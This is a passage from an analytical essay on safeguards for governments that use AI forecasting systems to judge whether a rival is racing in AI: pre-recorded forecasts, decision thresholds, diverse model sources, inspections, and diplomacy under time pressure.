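Officials could also mistake a market price that a system merely repeats for independent evidence, so the system should record its forecast before it receives the price. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their models the existing forecast first, the value the models added fell by about half. The final estimate can still use the price, because officials can compare it with the recorded forecast to see how much the price contributed. It also makes sense for analysts to write down their own estimates before reading the machine's. This gives them some protection against automation bias and leaves a record of how much the machine's estimate changed theirs.

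The KGB mistakenly treated a measure of strength as a warning of attack. A government could make that step visible by having one team forecast what the rival can build and another estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the rival were racing and if it were not. Suppose new data centres lead a minister to raise the probability that the rival is racing from 30% to 63%. The written estimates would show that this assumes a likelihood ratio of four, meaning the data centres are four times as likely if the rival is racing, and others could challenge that assumption.

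*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security leaders, proposes two measures of capability. The first is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. The second is how long it takes for computing power to become available after a government decides to take it over for national purposes. Both would be useful, but they could mislead officials who read intentions into them, as the VRYAN score did.

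Consulting several systems protects against one system's mistakes but not against shared ones. In the earlier example, five systems with closely correlated errors were hardly better than one. Their average was off by about 18 points, while the average of two systems with a correlation of only 0.3 would be off by about 16. A government therefore gains more by adding one system with different sources than by adding many that read the same news. Balakrishnan and colleagues' plan to give different models different data could achieve this, provided the secret reports aren't based on the newspapers. To check that, analysts need to trace each claim to its origin, as Mulchandani also insisted.

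Officials should also write down the cost of a false alarm and of a miss before they see the forecast. Otherwise they can choose whichever threshold supports what they already want to do. The costs differ between responses, so one forecast can justify some of them and not others. With invented costs, the earlier rule C/(C + L) gives:

| Response | Harm of a false alarm, if a miss does harm of 1 | Act above |
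|---|---|---|
| Order new satellite images | 1/19 | 5% |
| Raise the matter with the rival | 1/9 | 10% |
| Start a national sprint | 2 | 67% |

An alarm that is right one time in seven would be enough to justify the images and the conversation, but not nearly enough to justify the sprint. The downsides of a needless sprint include the rival's reaction, which Richard Perle left out.

That reaction needs its own forecast. If state A in the earlier example had first predicted B's reaction, it would have seen that speeding up would make B race too. A government could test its plans by giving an AI forecaster only what the rival can see, asking for the probability that the government is racing, then adding the planned announcement and asking again.

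This safeguard is the least proven. Language models often misjudged the size of such changes in the Freeciv tests, and a model may interpret an announcement differently from Chinese officials. Still, a predicted jump would be a reason to change the announcement or explain it to the rival first. Officials should also label the rival's next actions as a possible response to their own move, so that the system doesn't count them as new evidence of hostility.

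### What inspectors and envoys can find out

Unlike these safeguards, an inspection can give a government new information. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is racing at 30%, and that inspectors would find signs of a race in 80% of racing states and wrongly report them in 10% of others. If the inspectors find nothing, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.2/0.9, a probability of about 9%. By comparison, news of the rival's data centres moved the same estimate only from 30% to 34%.

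An inspection agreement also lets a state prove that it is holding back, which a rival's forecast cannot do. Inspections would help most if they were quick. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, each could risk stopping first if the other would notice almost immediately.

Inspections can miss things too, and Pruet and colleagues warn that important advances made inside a small data centre might be impossible to see from outside. If a racing state could keep its work away from the inspected sites half the time, inspectors would catch only 40% of racing states, and a clean report would lower the estimated chance that a state is racing from 30% to 22%. Pruet and colleagues also note that poor awareness of a rival feeds fears that invite a pre-emptive attack, which was one reason for transparency in arms control. But better awareness can also be dangerous, because it can make a state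 confident that it would win or expose a weakness in the other side's defences.

Talks provide a different kind of information. When Burns went to Moscow, for example, Putin would speak to him only by phone. Burns told him the United States believed Russia was preparing to invade, and Putin ignored it. According to the Taipei Times, Putin said his own intelligence agencies had told him that an American warship was over the Black Sea horizon with missiles that could reach him in minutes. Burns learned what Putin claimed to fear, but not whether the fear was real or an excuse. Neither the call nor the public warnings that followed stopped the invasion.

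A leader who has decided to attack has a strong reason to lie, so talks are weak evidence about intentions in the case that matters most. They are more useful between governments that are frightened of each other. State A could have called B to ask about the supposed speed-up, and B could have offered an inspection. A forecasting system can't make or accept such an offer. A can also tell B why it is building a data centre, and even if B doubts the explanation, it has an alternative to consider.

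### When there is no time

One objection is that officials will drop these safeguards in a crisis. Separate teams, independent estimates and calls to the rival take time, and speed is one of the main reasons for buying an automated system. Official attitudes have also changed. In 2024 John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, worried that a system deployed quickly might show unexpected behaviour two or three years later. In 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach and had to "move fast", as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Ratcliffe was talking about new technology in general, not about acting on forecasts, but an agency rushing to adopt AI may also act on its output too quickly.

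Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of analysis at the CIA, doubted that any president would accept "the black box just told me so" from the intelligence agencies. She said this in 2024, before AI forecasters had caught up with the best human forecasters. A president who has since seen a system be right for two years may ask fewer questions. An aide who wants to skip the human check could cite Berger and colleagues, since the machine alone did better in all six of their datasets. But those datasets had known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable record for a rival's intentions in an AI race.

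A government can do much of the work before a crisis. It can record how accurate past forecasts were, state how much harm a wrong decision would do, and set up a working line of communication with the rival. Running a second system with different sources takes minutes. The steps that people must carry out are slower, but most AI race decisions leave weeks or months for them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that policymakers who receive an early warning may decide it doesn't need their attention yet, and by the time it does, the weeks available for checking it may have passed. A government could guard against this by setting a date for the checks as soon as a forecast crosses the lowest threshold.

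A government could also limit which actions a forecast alone can trigger. Steps that are easy to reverse, such as ordering new satellite images or making a phone call, could go ahead at once, while a national sprint would need evidence from outside the forecasting system. Waiting for that evidence would usually do little harm, because a sprint takes months to produce anything. The delay could be very harmful if the rival were days from a decisive breakthrough, and a government that believed this would be the most tempted to ignore the rule.
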